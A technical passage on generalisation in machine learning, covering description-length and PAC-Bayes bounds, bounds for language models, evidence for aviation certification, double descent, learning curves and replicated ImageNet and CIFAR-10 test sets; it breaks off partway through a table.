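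The gap was about 90 points with random labels and 14 with real ones, although the network, the training procedure and the number of examples were the same. A bound that holds for every population has to cover random labels, so if it ignores both the labels and the finished model, it must be at least 90 points for the real labels too. The result also extends to larger datasets, since a larger network learned about 95% of the random labels that Zhang and colleagues gave to ImageNet's training images.

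Many theorists responded with bounds that depend on the trained model, for example on the size of its weights (their "norm"). These have a mixed record. *MLEAP* (Belkacem, Ioualalen and colleagues), a two-year study for EASA on ways to meet the agency's objectives, lists misunderstood generalisation bounds among the main pitfalls, because some norm-based measures correlate negatively with generalisation. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2020) had found the same in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, which compares more than 40 measures on over 10,000 trained networks. An applicant who used such a measure to choose between two models could end up with the worse one.

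*Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (Nagarajan and Kolter, 2019) reports that several norm-based bounds grow as the training set grows, while the actual error falls. It also argues more generally against bounds that hold simultaneously for every model that training is likely to return. In its example, each input has an informative part, which points one way for positive examples and the opposite way for negative ones, and a noise part with a huge number of coordinates. Gradient descent builds a linear classifier by adding up the training examples, each multiplied by its label, so the weights contain the informative direction plus a copy of every training example's noise. Two random directions in so many dimensions are almost at right angles, so this stored noise hardly matters on a new input and the classifier is nearly always right.

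Reversing the noise in every training example gives a training set exactly as probable as the original, since the noise is symmetric. But the classifier's stored copy of each example's original noise counts against the altered example and outweighs the informative part, so the classifier gets the whole altered set wrong. A bound on the difference between T and R that holds for all likely models and training sets together must cover this combination, where T is 100% and R is close to zero, so the bound must be nearly 100 percentage points. Narrowing the family to the models that gradient descent finds doesn't help, since this classifier is one of them.

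I would not read this as the end of such bounds, and the escape is visible in the example itself.

The altered data make the classifier look worse than it is, but an upper bound on the error rate only has to rule out that a model looks better than it is. The argument therefore applies to proofs that limit the difference in both directions, as the standard ones do. *In Defense of Uniform Convergence* (Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy, 2020) avoids the problem in another way, by bounding the error rate of a simpler stand-in for the trained model and then accounting for the difference between the two.

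Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2024) prove in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* that once models are large enough to memorise their data, no bound computed from the training set and the trained model can be close to the true error for every algorithm and every population. A tight bound requires a guess about which functions are likely to be right, much as learning itself requires an inductive bias. A developer can make this guess in a way that keeps the bound valid, though loose, if the guess is wrong.

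### Charging for description length

The bound for N functions gives each function an equal share of δ, the permitted chance of failure. A developer can instead give larger shares to functions with short descriptions. This requires a file format for models, fixed before anyone sees the data, in which no complete file is the beginning of another. Write |h| for the length in bits of the file that describes h. For any such format, the sum of 2^(−|h|) over all files is at most 1, so the developer can allot h the share δ·2^(−|h|) without exceeding δ in total. Hoeffding's inequality then gives

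R(h) ≤ T(h) + √( (|h|·ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2m )

With 1.2 million training examples, the gap between a 10 kB model's error rates on the training data and on new inputs is at most about 15 percentage points. The bound rises to 48 points at 100 kB and 152 points at 1 MB, where it is vacuous because the gap can't exceed 100 points. If the 10 kB model makes no training errors, the sharper bound for that case puts its error rate on new inputs below 5%.

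The number of weights does not appear in the formula. A network with a million weights can have a short description if most of them are zero or share a few values. Random labels can't be compressed, because there are fewer than 2^m files shorter than m bits. A model that reproduces m random yes/no labels therefore almost always needs a file of about m bits. For a file of that size, the formula gives a gap of 59 points, which is above the model's actual 50% error rate on new inputs. So the bound can be tight for a network trained on real labels even though it is vacuous when the same network is trained on random ones.

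A poorly chosen format makes files longer and the bound looser, but the bound still holds. The developer must choose the format before training, because any model can have a one-bit file in a format made for it afterwards. The developer may start from an existing model if its training did not involve the new examples. In fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, the file then only has to describe the changes to that model.

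EASA mentions compression as a way to get stronger bounds, but the guarantee covers the compressed model and depends on that model's training error. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale*, Zhou, Veitch and colleagues (2019) compressed a network for ImageNet's 1,000 categories and showed that its error rate was at most 96.5%. Guessing gives 99.9%, so the bound is not vacuous, but it is too weak to justify relying on a product. *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2022) lowered the bound for CIFAR-10 to about 58%, compared with 90% for guessing.

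The compressed model's guarantee can be extended to the original network. The original can only be wrong where the compressed model is wrong or where the two disagree, so its error rate is at most the compressed model's error rate plus the disagreement rate. Measuring disagreement requires fresh inputs from the population but no labels. If the compressed model's error rate is at most 10% and the disagreement rate is at most 2%, the original's error rate is at most 12%. The permitted chance of failure is split between the bounds on those two rates.

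### Randomised models and PAC-Bayes bounds

A file has to fix every weight exactly, although many networks work about as well after small changes to their weights. PAC-Bayes bounds take advantage of this tolerance. Before seeing the data, the developer chooses a probability distribution P over functions, called the prior. After training, the developer chooses another distribution, Q. The certified model is randomised: for each prediction, it draws a function from Q and uses that. If R(Q) and T(Q) are its average error rate and average training error, then with probability at least 1 − δ, for every Q at once,

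R(Q) ≤ T(Q) + √( (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√m/δ)) / 2m )

KL(Q‖P), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of ln(Q(h)/P(h)) over functions h drawn from Q. It is small when Q is close to the prior P. Suppose Q always returns the same function h. If P gives N functions equal probability, the divergence is ln N, and the result is the bound for N functions with a slightly larger logarithmic term. If P gives each function the probability 2^(−|h|), the divergence is |h| ln 2, which is the term for description length.

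Suppose the prior spreads a weight evenly between −1 and 1, and the network works equally well with that weight anywhere in an interval of width 0.02. If Q spreads the weight evenly over that interval, the weight adds ln 100, or 6.6 bits, to the KL divergence between Q and the prior, compared with the 32 bits that an exact value might take. A weight that hardly affects the network's performance can be spread over a much wider interval, so it adds almost nothing.

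Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, applied this to a network with about 471,000 weights that classified handwritten digits as 0 to 4 or 5 to 9. They trained it normally on 55,000 images, then put a bell curve around each weight and adjusted the curves' centres and widths to make the bound as low as possible. They centred the prior on the random weights from which training had started. The divergence came to about 5,100, equivalent to a file of less than 1 kB. A sharper version of the formula above then bounds the error rate at 16.1%.

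On test images, this randomised network was wrong 3.4% of the time. The original network was wrong only 1.8% of the time, but the bound does not cover it. With random labels, the bound was above 100%, so the method correctly gave no guarantee of accuracy. For comparison, 340 errors on 10,000 held-out images would give an exact test-set bound of about 3.7%. Dziugaite and Roy's achievement was to get any useful bound from the training data alone for a network with more weights than examples.

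Later work obtained bounds much closer to the measured error by using part of the training data to choose the prior. In *Tighter Risk Certificates for Neural Networks* (2021), Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues obtained a bound of about 1.5% for a randomised network that recognises all ten digits and misclassifies about 1.0% of test images. The examples used to choose the prior no longer count towards m, so the method resembles holding out a test set, except that the remaining examples can still be used in training.

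### Bounds for language models

A language model predicts the next token of a text, where a token is a word or part of a word, so the text itself supplies the labels. The usual loss is −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Giving equal probability to all 50,257 tokens of GPT-2, an early model from OpenAI, results in a loss of 15.6 bits per token. The formulas above don't directly apply, because this loss has no upper limit and neighbouring tokens are far from independent.

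Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, capped the loss by mixing a little uniform random guessing into every prediction, and treated whole documents as the independent examples. To give the model a short description, they trained the smallest GPT-2 network, with 124 million weights, so that a much smaller set of numbers determined all changes to its starting weights. The resulting bounds are about 12.1 bits per token for the loss and about 96% for how often the model's top guess is wrong. Both are better than random guessing, but they apply to a heavily restricted model that writes poor text.

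*Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) counts individual tokens as examples instead of whole documents, which gives far more examples from the same training set. At each position, the proof compares the actual loss with the loss expected given all the text so far. Each difference has an expected value of zero even though the tokens depend on one another, and an inequality similar to Hoeffding's limits how far the average difference can be from zero. Because there are more examples, the models need much less compression. The bounds are non-vacuous for models up to LLaMA2-70B, which has 70 billion weights, after rounding the weights to a few bits each.

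This bound is narrower in scope because it covers only a fresh next token after the contexts in the training data, averaged over those contexts, and not the model's performance on new documents. A user's prompt is a new context, so for most purposes the bound over documents is more useful, even though it looks weaker.

In *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) also use tokens, and study how the bound changes as models grow. A common way to allocate a fixed amount of computing power uses about 20 training tokens per weight. If rounding leaves 4 bits per weight, the description takes 0.2 bits per token whatever the size of the model. Their bound also depends on how much the loss varies and how much the rounding degrades the model, and both decrease in larger models. The guaranteed gap for the rounded models therefore shrinks with scale,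 even though the number of weights rises.

All three results are about predicting text. A model with low loss can still give false answers, because the population's text also contains falsehoods. Developers also usually train a model further before releasing it, which changes both the model and the task, so a claim about the released assistant needs examples and a loss specific to the new task.

### What applicants can use

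*Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, engineers from Leonardo, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, describes the usual evidence for LM-04 as a mix of extensive testing and theoretical analysis. It adds that EASA will not at first accept learned components at the two most critical assurance levels. Two projects from 2026 do not rely on a bound from the training data.

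In *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator*, Valot, Mechouche and colleagues (2026) use a test set to bound the error of a network that estimates a helicopter's weight at take-off from 14 flight measurements. They require the average error on test data to be below 3% of the maximum take-off weight. They also require at least 99% confidence that the average error on the population is within 5% of the test figure, and therefore below 3.15%. If the standard deviation of the errors is about equal to their average, this requires about 2,650 independent take-offs, which a manufacturer with a worldwide fleet can collect.

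Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, consider statistical testing insufficient for a large input space. Their networks compress a table that lists the right collision-avoidance advice for every point on a grid of situations. They run each network on the entire grid, find that the best designs reproduce at least 97% of the table, and store the entries the network gets wrong in a small lookup table that overrides it. The combined system is correct at every grid point. This works because all the answers were computed beforehand, which isn't possible for a model that reads X-rays or detects scratches.

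The choice of method also affects how useful LM-14 is. If the bound comes from the training data, the test set provides a real check, but a weak one when the bound is loose. Dziugaite and Roy's network would have passed with a test error of 10%. A failure would be more informative. Correctly derived bounds rarely fail, so it would suggest that the examples were not independent draws from one population. If the bound comes from the test set, it is the test error plus a margin, so checking it on the same test set is pointless and the applicant needs a second one.

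Bounds computed from the training data avoid the need to hold out labelled examples, which matters most when examples are scarce. *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?* tested PAC-Bayes bounds of this kind on simple artificial tasks with about 30 examples. The tightest test-set bounds gave better guarantees than the PAC-Bayes bounds, even when the priors and formulas were tuned to make the PAC-Bayes bounds as tight as possible.

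## Why large networks generalise, and what more labelled data adds

In Zhang, Bengio and colleagues' experiment, the network that reproduced 50,000 random labels classified about 86% of new images correctly when trained on the real labels. Countless other functions fit the real labels equally well but are useless on new images, so training must have an inductive bias towards the useful ones. In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, Wilson (2025) argues that explaining this requires no new theory, and supports the argument with a model much simpler than a network.

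### A polynomial that can memorise

The model is a polynomial with 151 adjustable coefficients:

f(x) = w₀ + w₁x + w₂x² + … + w₁₅₀x¹⁵⁰

It can pass through any 151 points with different values of x, even if their heights are random. Training minimises the misfit to the data plus a penalty that is stricter for higher powers:

loss = misfit + Σ γ^j · w_j², with γ greater than 1

Suppose there are three training points on the line y = x, at x = −1, 0 and 1, and misfit is weighted so heavily that the curve has to pass through all of them. Infinitely many of these polynomials do. If γ were 1, every power would have the same penalty, and the polynomial with the smallest total penalty would give each of the 75 odd powers a coefficient of 1/75. That curve is almost flat around zero and rises steeply just before x = 1. At x = 0.5 it predicts 0.009, where the line gives 0.5. With γ = 10, the smallest-penalty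 curve has a coefficient of about 0.99 on x, 0.0099 on x³ and next to nothing on the rest, and it predicts 0.496. Both curves come from the same family and have no training error, so their predictions differ only because of the penalty.

Wilson blames the equal penalty for a well-known textbook's conclusion that the best polynomial has intermediate order. Limiting the model to low powers also prevents wild curves, but it fails when the true function is complicated. In Wilson's experiments on three problems, a 15th-order polynomial with the graded penalty did at least as well as both a quadratic and an unpenalised 15th-order polynomial at every training set size. Wilson calls this kind of preference a soft inductive bias because it makes some functions less likely without excluding them. The preference still has to suit the problem. For example, γ = 10 would be a bad choice if the true function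 were the one that stays flat and then shoots up.

Wilson uses "benign overfitting" to mean that a model can fit pure noise and yet generalises well from structured data. Others use it for a more surprising case, in which a model fits some wrong labels exactly and still predicts well. Wilson reproduces that case with a Gaussian process, a statistical method from well before deep learning that can match any labels but favours smooth functions. As the share of wrong labels in CIFAR-10 grew, it still fitted every training label, and its accuracy on new images declined steadily instead of collapsing. A model can do this by following a simple function almost everywhere, with a narrow spike at each mislabelled example, because new inputs rarely land in a spike. The polynomial with γ = 10 is bad at this, since narrow spikes need high powers, and a wrong label bends its curve over a wide range.

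### Double descent

As a model gets more parameters, its error on new inputs sometimes falls, rises and then falls again, which researchers call double descent. Manfred Opper and colleagues described it in 1989. Wilson demonstrates it with a linear model, which predicts using a weighted sum of features, where each feature is the correct answer plus its own random noise.

With a few features, the model can average out some of the noise. When there are as many features as training examples, generally only one set of weights fits every label. Fitting them exactly tends to require large weights with opposite signs, which magnify the noise in a new input. With far more features than examples, infinitely many sets of weights fit, and the standard method picks the set with the smallest weights. These weights are spread over all the features, so the noise largely cancels.

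The polynomial example shows why extra parameters can help. Only one quadratic passes through the three points, so a penalty can't affect which one is chosen. With higher powers, many curves pass through them, and the lowest penalty among those curves can only fall or stay the same as more powers are added, because every earlier curve is still available with the new coefficients set to zero. The error on new inputs peaks near the model size at which only one curve fits the data. Wilson finds the same rise and fall in an image network, ResNet-18, as its layers get wider. A developer whose validation error rises with a larger model may therefore see it fall again with a much larger one, although only a measurement can confirm this.

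### Architecture or gradient descent

The polynomial's loss included an explicit penalty, but the loss for the network in the random-label experiment did not, so the network's tendency to learn simple functions must have another source. One possibility is the architecture. Perhaps most of the weight settings that fit the data compute simple functions, and any method of finding one would work. The other possibility is gradient descent, which might find unusually good settings among many bad ones that also fit the data.

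Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, studied functions that turn seven yes/no values into one yes/no answer. There are 128 possible inputs and 2^128 such functions. The networks trained on 64 of the inputs until they made no mistakes on them, and were then tested on the other 64. A learner that picked at random from all the functions that fit the training examples did no better than chance. A network whose random starting weights had a standard deviation of 1 did well on simple target functions, and one with a standard deviation of 8 did significantly worse. Both did badly on very complex targets.

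About 2^K functions need K bits to describe, so complex functions vastly outnumber simple ones. The two networks differ in whether their preference for simple functions is strong enough to offset this. When Mingard and colleagues drew random weights for the first network, the probability of any one function fell about as fast as the number of functions grew, so simple and complex functions turned up about equally often. In the second network, the simplest functions were still about 10^25 times more probable than the average function, but complex functions turned up more often because there were so many more of them. The experiment changes both the preference of random weights and the weights from which gradient descent starts, so it can't fully separate the two candidate explanations. However, Mingard and colleagues also find that drawing random weights until they fit the training examples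 gives roughly the same mix of functions as training.

A more direct test is to replace gradient descent with that procedure, known as "guess and check". Chiang and colleagues found that it generalised about as well as gradient descent, which is part of Wilson's evidence that the optimiser is not essential. Peleg and Hein later pointed out confounding factors in that experiment and found that guess and check generalised worse, especially in wide networks.

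In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) studied a problem small enough to prove results about. The task is to reconstruct a 5×5 table of numbers from 15 measurements, each a weighted sum of the entries. The table has a simple pattern in which every row is a multiple of the same row. The model is a product of weight matrices, much like a network with its nonlinear steps removed or simplified. Alexander and colleagues ran eight trials for each setting and compared the typical error on what the measurements did not determine.

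As the network got wider, guess and check got worse until it did no better than a single random draw that ignored the data. Gradient descent did well at every width, though less well with one type of nonlinear step. In a very wide network, random weights produce a table whose entries are almost independent, so matching the 15 measurements does not help predict the rest. Adding layers improved guess and check, which approached the performance of gradient descent by ten layers. A product of many random matrices nearly always has rows that are multiples of one another, so almost every guess already has the right pattern. The proof for depth assumes that the target has this pattern, and would not apply to other targets.

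In *Deep lifts*, Madhow and Wang (2026) proved an error bound for deep networks built from the common ReLU neuron, which outputs zero if its input is negative, but ran no experiments. Their learner picks uniformly at random from all the weight settings within a fixed range that fit the data. If a network of width w and depth d can explain the data, a network of width W and depth D chosen this way has an error rate of at most about w·d·W·D/n after n examples, leaving out constants and logarithms. If the large network is 1,000 wide and 10 deep and the small one is 10 wide and 3 deep, the bound becomes useful at around 300,000 examples, while a bound based on the VC dimension would need about 100 million.

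The proof counts the ways to embed the small network inside the large one. If the surplus neurons are switched off, most of the weights attached to them can take any value without changing the output. A very large volume of settings therefore reproduces the small network, far larger than the volume that fits the data by accident. The result also allows for wrong labels, but if a share ε of the labels is wrong, the guaranteed error is about W·ε. For a network 1,000 wide, this guarantee is vacuous unless well under one label in 1,000 is wrong, but Northcutt and colleagues found that an average of at least 3.3% of labels were wrong in well-known test sets.

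These two results are compatible. Madhow and Wang's bound also gets worse with width when the number of examples stays the same, and Alexander and colleagues used only 15 examples. Their wide networks show that the optimiser can be essential, so Wilson's view does not hold for every architecture. Nobody can test whether the optimiser is essential for the networks in everyday use by guessing weights at random, because a random guess almost never fits a large dataset.

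*A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning* (Litman and Guo, 2026) describes how the optimiser can help a network generalise. Gradient descent computes each step from a small batch of examples. A real pattern pushes the model's predictions in the same direction in every batch, so its effect grows in proportion to the number of steps. Chance features of individual batches push in varying directions, so their combined effect grows like a random walk, typically with the square root of the number of steps. After 10,000 steps of equal size, the pattern has moved the predictions 10,000 units and the chance features about 100. Going over the same data repeatedly weakens this effect, because the quirks of a finite training set recur. The theory includes a further term for this, which shrinks as the dataset grows. Part of the label noise also ends up in combinations of training outputs that don't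 affect new predictions. Gradient descent could therefore help even where the architecture already favours simple functions.

### How much theory explains

Wilson's claim that old theory suffices rests on PAC-Bayes bounds and the bounds that grow with the model's description length. Both allow a family of functions of any size, as long as the trained model is simple. Larger networks often compress better after training. Wilson cites an error bound of 16.6% for an image classifier on CIFAR-10. This is much lower than the 58% that Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues obtained by compression, because it uses some of the data to choose the prior.

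Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, show that a low bound on error may explain little. They found that most of Lotfi and colleagues' compression bound is the compressed network's training error, which the original network does not make. The complexity term barely changes as examples are added, on both an easy dataset and a harder one. The bound is valid, but it mainly measures how much accuracy the network loses when it is compressed.

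Many other measures are fragile, meaning that they change drastically when performance does not. Zhang and Louis trained a network called ResNet-50 on FashionMNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothes, and tracked its path norm, which multiplies the weights along each route from input to output and adds up the results. With one version of gradient descent, the path norm started at around 100,000 and fell steadily as the training set grew. With another version, Adam, it was around 0.1 and no longer moved in one direction. With a step size ten times smaller, it was back above 100,000. The error on test images hardly changed. In some networks, the overall scale of the weights does not affect the output, so a developer can inflate such a measure as much as they like without changing any predictions.

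One measure that did well in these tests uses the probability that random weights fit the training labels. It correctly ranked three datasets by difficulty, but its value is the same for every optimiser, so it cannot show what gradient descent contributes.

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, consider present understanding primitive and want a theory closer to physics. It would predict averages that experiments can check, such as the error of a given network on a given dataset, instead of proving bounds for the worst case. Such predictions already work for some simplified networks. They disagree with Wilson less than the titles suggest. Wilson shows that good generalisation from a huge network is consistent with known theorems, but also lists open questions, including why larger networks favour simpler functions. The 86% is consistent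 with those theorems, but no current theory would have predicted it.

A developer who needs a guarantee can often do without an explanation of why the model works. A guarantee requires a valid derivation and numbers that the developer can compute, and a held-out test provides both. An explanation has to track what makes some models better than others, and may involve quantities that nobody can measure. Li and Xu (2026), in *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, give a bound that illustrates this difference. Each layer adds to the bound's complexity measure in proportion to its size and to the number of directions that its outputs actually use. In their experiments this complexity decreases as networks get larger, as an explanation should. But the version of the bound that holds unconditionally depends on the unknown population, and the version that uses only training data needs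 a condition that they leave as an open problem.

Explanations of why large networks generalise are still useful for anticipating failures. For example, a preference for simple functions also favours simple cues that work only in the training population, such as the codes stamped on Larson and Leach's tobacco documents.

### Learning curves

A learning curve shows how the error on new inputs changes with the number of training examples, n. It often follows a power law with a floor:

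error = a·n^(−b) + c

Here c is the error that would remain with unlimited data, because of wrong labels, uninformative inputs or a model that is too small. More data reduces the rest of the error, and b determines how fast. Halving this reducible error takes 2^(1/b) times as many examples, which is four times as many if b is 0.5, about ten times if b is 0.3, and about a thousand times if b is 0.1. The table shows the curve for a = 1.27, b = 0.3 and c = 0.02.

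| Training examples | Reducible error | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 16% | 18% |
| 10,000 | 8% | 10% |
| 100,000 | 4% | 6% |
| 1,000,000 | 2% | 4% |
| 10,000,000 | 1% | 3% |

The first 9,000 additional examples reduce error by eight percentage points, while the last nine million reduce it by only one. Correcting labels or adding more informative inputs may then be a better use of the budget, because both lower the error floor.

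To estimate such a curve, a developer trains the model on random subsets of increasing size, adjusts the training settings for each size on validation data, and measures every model on the same test set. If the sizes grow by a constant factor, three results are enough for a rough fit. Suppose the error is 18% with 1,000 examples, 10% with 10,000 and 6% with 100,000. The second drop, 4 points, is half the first, 8 points, which gives b = 0.3. Further drops would be 2, 1, 0.5 and so on, which add up to 4 points and leave a floor of 2%. The predicted error with a million examples is 4%.

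A curve fitted to only three points can shift a lot with a small error in one of them. On a test set of 2,000 cases, an error rate of 6% has a standard deviation of about half a percentage point. If the third result had been 6.5%, the same calculation would give a floor of 3.8% and a prediction of 5%. If it had been 5.5%, the floor would be below zero, which is impossible, and the prediction would be 3%. It is better to use more training-set sizes, repeat each one with different random subsets, and leave the largest out of the fit to test whether the curve predicts it.

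A curve that fits the existing results well can still fail at larger dataset sizes. The new examples may come from another source, or the model may become too small to benefit from them. Double descent can also raise the error for a while, when adding data to a model of fixed size brings it to the point where it can only just fit the data. Simon and colleagues describe power laws as a robust finding for the test loss of large networks, but an error rate need not follow the same curve as the loss. They add that nobody knows why the laws hold or what determines b in realistic cases. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, similarly warns that a scaling law may summarise results without fully explaining them. An extrapolated curve therefore helps to plan a labelling budget, but it comes with no confidence level, and a claim about the final model needs its own test.

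### Which examples to add

The formula treats all examples as equally informative. If a dataset of 100,000 files contains ten copies each of only 10,000 different examples, the error on the curve above would be around 10% instead of 6%. The developer may not notice if copies have also ended up in the test set, as in Larson and Leach's collection. But some repetition is legitimate. If an office receives the same form every day, that form's frequency is part of the population and should count in the test.

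Random sampling is also an inefficient way to find rare cases. A kind of case that occurs once in 10,000 has a 37% chance of being missing from a random sample of 10,000, and a 5% chance of being missing from one of 30,000. This alone can produce a power law. Suppose the model gets a kind of case right after one example, and the k-th most common kind occurs with a frequency proportional to k^(−1.43). A random sample of n examples includes most of the kinds that occur more often than once in n cases, and the total frequency of the missing kinds shrinks roughly as n^(−0.3). Simon and colleagues list explanations like this, based on the structure of the task, among several candidates.

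In this simplified model, choosing the examples greatly reduces the data needed. If a developer collected one example of each kind, starting with the most common, the error would fall as n^(−0.43), and halving it would take five times the data instead of ten. This requires knowing the kinds beforehand. A common substitute is to look for examples that an existing model gets wrong, but this also turns up wrong labels. Suppose 3% of the labels are wrong and the model is right on 95% of cases, whether or not the label is correct. With two possible labels, about 37% of the examples on which the model and the label disagree are then mislabelled. *Hard or Mislabeled?* reports a similar figure, 41%, for ImageNet-Hard, which consists of such cases. A training algorithm has little basis for distinguishing a single example of a rare kind from a single wrong label, so people need to check the selected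 labels before the model is trained on them.

Selected examples are no longer a random sample of the population, so the bounds from training data do not apply to them without adjustment. The test set still has to be a random sample, or a stratified sample with the right weights.

Choosing which examples to label matters most for small groups. Suppose a group makes up 1% of the population, its error follows the curve in the table, and only examples from the group reduce that error. A random training set of 100,000 contains about 1,000 examples from the group, so the model is wrong on 18% of the group's cases, compared with an average of about 6%. Reducing the group's error to 10% takes 9,000 more examples from the group. Finding them by random sampling would mean labelling another 900,000 cases.

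## Repeating the test on freshly collected data

Developers have compared and adjusted their models on well-known public test sets for years, so these sets no longer count as held out. To find out how much this has distorted the results, researchers can build a second test set using the original procedure and evaluate the same models on it.

Write S for the share of errors on a test set and R for the error rate on the population behind it. The change from the old test to the new one then has three parts:

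S_new − S_old = (R_old − S_old) + (R_new − R_old) + (S_new − R_new)

The difference between a model's scores on the old and new test sets has three parts. The first grows if developers tuned their models to the old test set. The second comes from differences between the populations the two sets were drawn from, since repeating a collection procedure rarely reproduces a population exactly. The third comes from chance in which cases ended up in the new set. An experimenter observes only the total and has to work out the parts from other evidence.

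### Two rebuilt image tests

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) rebuilt the test sets of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The creators of CIFAR-10 had picked its images from a collection of 80 million small pictures that search engines returned for about 75,000 nouns. Recht and colleagues traced every CIFAR-10 image back to its noun and collected new pictures for the most common nouns in nearly the same proportions. The proportions affect which kinds of objects a category contains. In the "airplane" category, for example, the most common noun is "stealth bomber". One researcher picked about 9,000 candidates using the original instructions for labellers, and another discarded the unclear ones. After the team also removed near-duplicates of old images, about 2,000 new ones remained.

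For ImageNet, Recht and colleagues searched the photo site Flickr for pictures from about the same years as the originals. Crowd workers saw 48 pictures at a time and selected those that showed a given category, such as goldfish. At least ten workers judged each picture, and the share who selected it is its selection frequency. The workers also judged some of the old images, so that they could choose ten new pictures per category with selection frequencies similar to the old ones.

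Every model did worse on the new images. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, where the best model of the time went from 82.9% to 72.2%. The best CIFAR-10 model went from 98.4% to 95.5%, so its error rate nearly tripled, from 1.6% to 4.5%. Its 160 errors on the 10,000 old images would have given an exact upper bound of about 1.8% on its error rate. Chance can't explain drops of this size, because the new test sets measure accuracy to within about one point.

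The ranking of the models hardly changed. The best CIFAR-10 model remained the best, and AlexNet, the network that made deep learning popular in 2012, stayed in 64th place on ImageNet. A straight line predicts the new accuracy well from the old one, both in percent:

CIFAR-10: new = 1.69 × old − 72.7

ImageNet: new = 1.11 × old − 20.2

This is evidence against overfitting through reuse of the test set. Each point gained on the old test came with more than a point on the new one. If later models had scored higher because their developers tuned them to the old images, the gains would have shrunk on new images, and the slopes would be below 1. However, the slopes can't rule out overfitting that raised every model's score by the same amount, because that would leave them unchanged. Recht and colleagues suggest that creators of future datasets keep a second test set from the original collection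 hidden for several years, which would reveal either kind of overfitting.

They also tested other explanations for the CIFAR-10 drop. About 8% of the old test images have near-duplicates in the training set, but these account for less than one percentage point of the drop. Adding half of the new images to the training data raised one network's accuracy on the other half from 84.9% to at most 85.4%. A network trained to tell old images from new ones was right at most 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Nine graduate students labelled the images that models found hardest, and on average did no worse on the new images than on the old ones.

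On ImageNet, accuracy on the new data depended heavily on which pictures were chosen. Recht and colleagues built three test sets from the same Flickr candidates and checked the labels in each. The sets differed in their average selection frequency, which is the share of human raters who said a picture matched its label. Accuracy was 11.8 points lower than on the original test set when that average was 0.73, 3.2 points lower when it was 0.85, and 2.1 points higher when it was 0.93.

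### A bias in the choice of pictures

The 11.8-point drop comes from the set that was meant to match the old one. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) argue in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* that it did not match, because ten workers give only a rough measure of selection frequency. They compare the problem to matching fair coins with coins rigged to always land heads. If someone flips each fair coin ten times and keeps those that land heads every time, the kept coins have the same results as the rigged ones but are still fair. Similarly, most Flickr candidates are poor examples of their category, so one that seven or eight workers out of ten select has often been lucky. An old ImageNet picture with the same result is probably a better example than that result indicates, because ImageNet's creators had already filtered out the poor ones.

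In their simplified model, with n workers per picture, a share n/(n + α + β) of the new test set has the intended selection frequencies, and the rest is no better than the unfiltered candidates. The constants α and β describe how selection frequencies vary among the candidates. If both are 2, then 29% of the new set is effectively unfiltered with 10 workers per picture, and 9% with 40.

Engstrom and colleagues then had 40 workers judge each picture. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the old pictures and 80.7% for the new ones, although the original measurements had put the new ones slightly ahead. Reweighting the new pictures to match the old ones on these better measurements cut the accuracy drop by about half, from 11.7 points to 5.7. Modelling the noise that remains even with 40 workers cut it further, to 3.6 points, give or take 1.5, but this step depends on assumptions about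 the shape of the distributions.

The correction also lowers the slope of the line for ImageNet to 1.01, with an uncertainty of 0.09, so each point that later models gain on the original test now corresponds to about one point on the new test, rather than more than one. The remaining 3.6-point drop could come from tuning, from other differences between the pictures, or from workers judging by different standards years later. The explanation based on selection frequencies does not extend to the CIFAR-10 drop, because the researchers picked those images themselves without measuring selection frequencies.

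### Accuracy on a line

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, tested more than 3,000 models on old and new data from several sources. Plotting accuracy on the new data against accuracy on the old gives the straightest lines on the probit scale, which converts an accuracy into a position on the bell curve. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. On this scale, a line accounts for over 99% of the variation in accuracy on both rebuilt test sets. Changing a model's size, training time or number of training examples moved it along the line but not off it, and older methods such as nearest neighbours fell on the same line.

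Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of how such lines could arise. Suppose the difficulty of the images in a test set follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and each model has a skill s. The model classifies an image of difficulty τ correctly with probability Φ(s − τ), where Φ converts a position on the bell curve back into a probability. Averaging over the images gives

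accuracy = Φ( (s − μ) / √(σ² + 1) )

On the probit scale, accuracy on any test set is then a linear function of skill, so accuracies on two test sets are linearly related. If the new images are harder on average but vary in difficulty as much as the original ones, every model loses the same amount on this scale. The table shows this calculation for six of the models Recht and colleagues tested.

| Test and model | Old accuracy | New accuracy | Drop in points | Drop on probit scale |
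|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, best network | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 | 0.45 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG network | 93.0% | 84.9% | 8.1 | 0.44 |
| CIFAR-10, random features | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 | 0.45 |
| ImageNet, best network | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 | 0.36 |
| ImageNet, VGG network | 74.2% | 61.9% | 12.3 | 0.35 |
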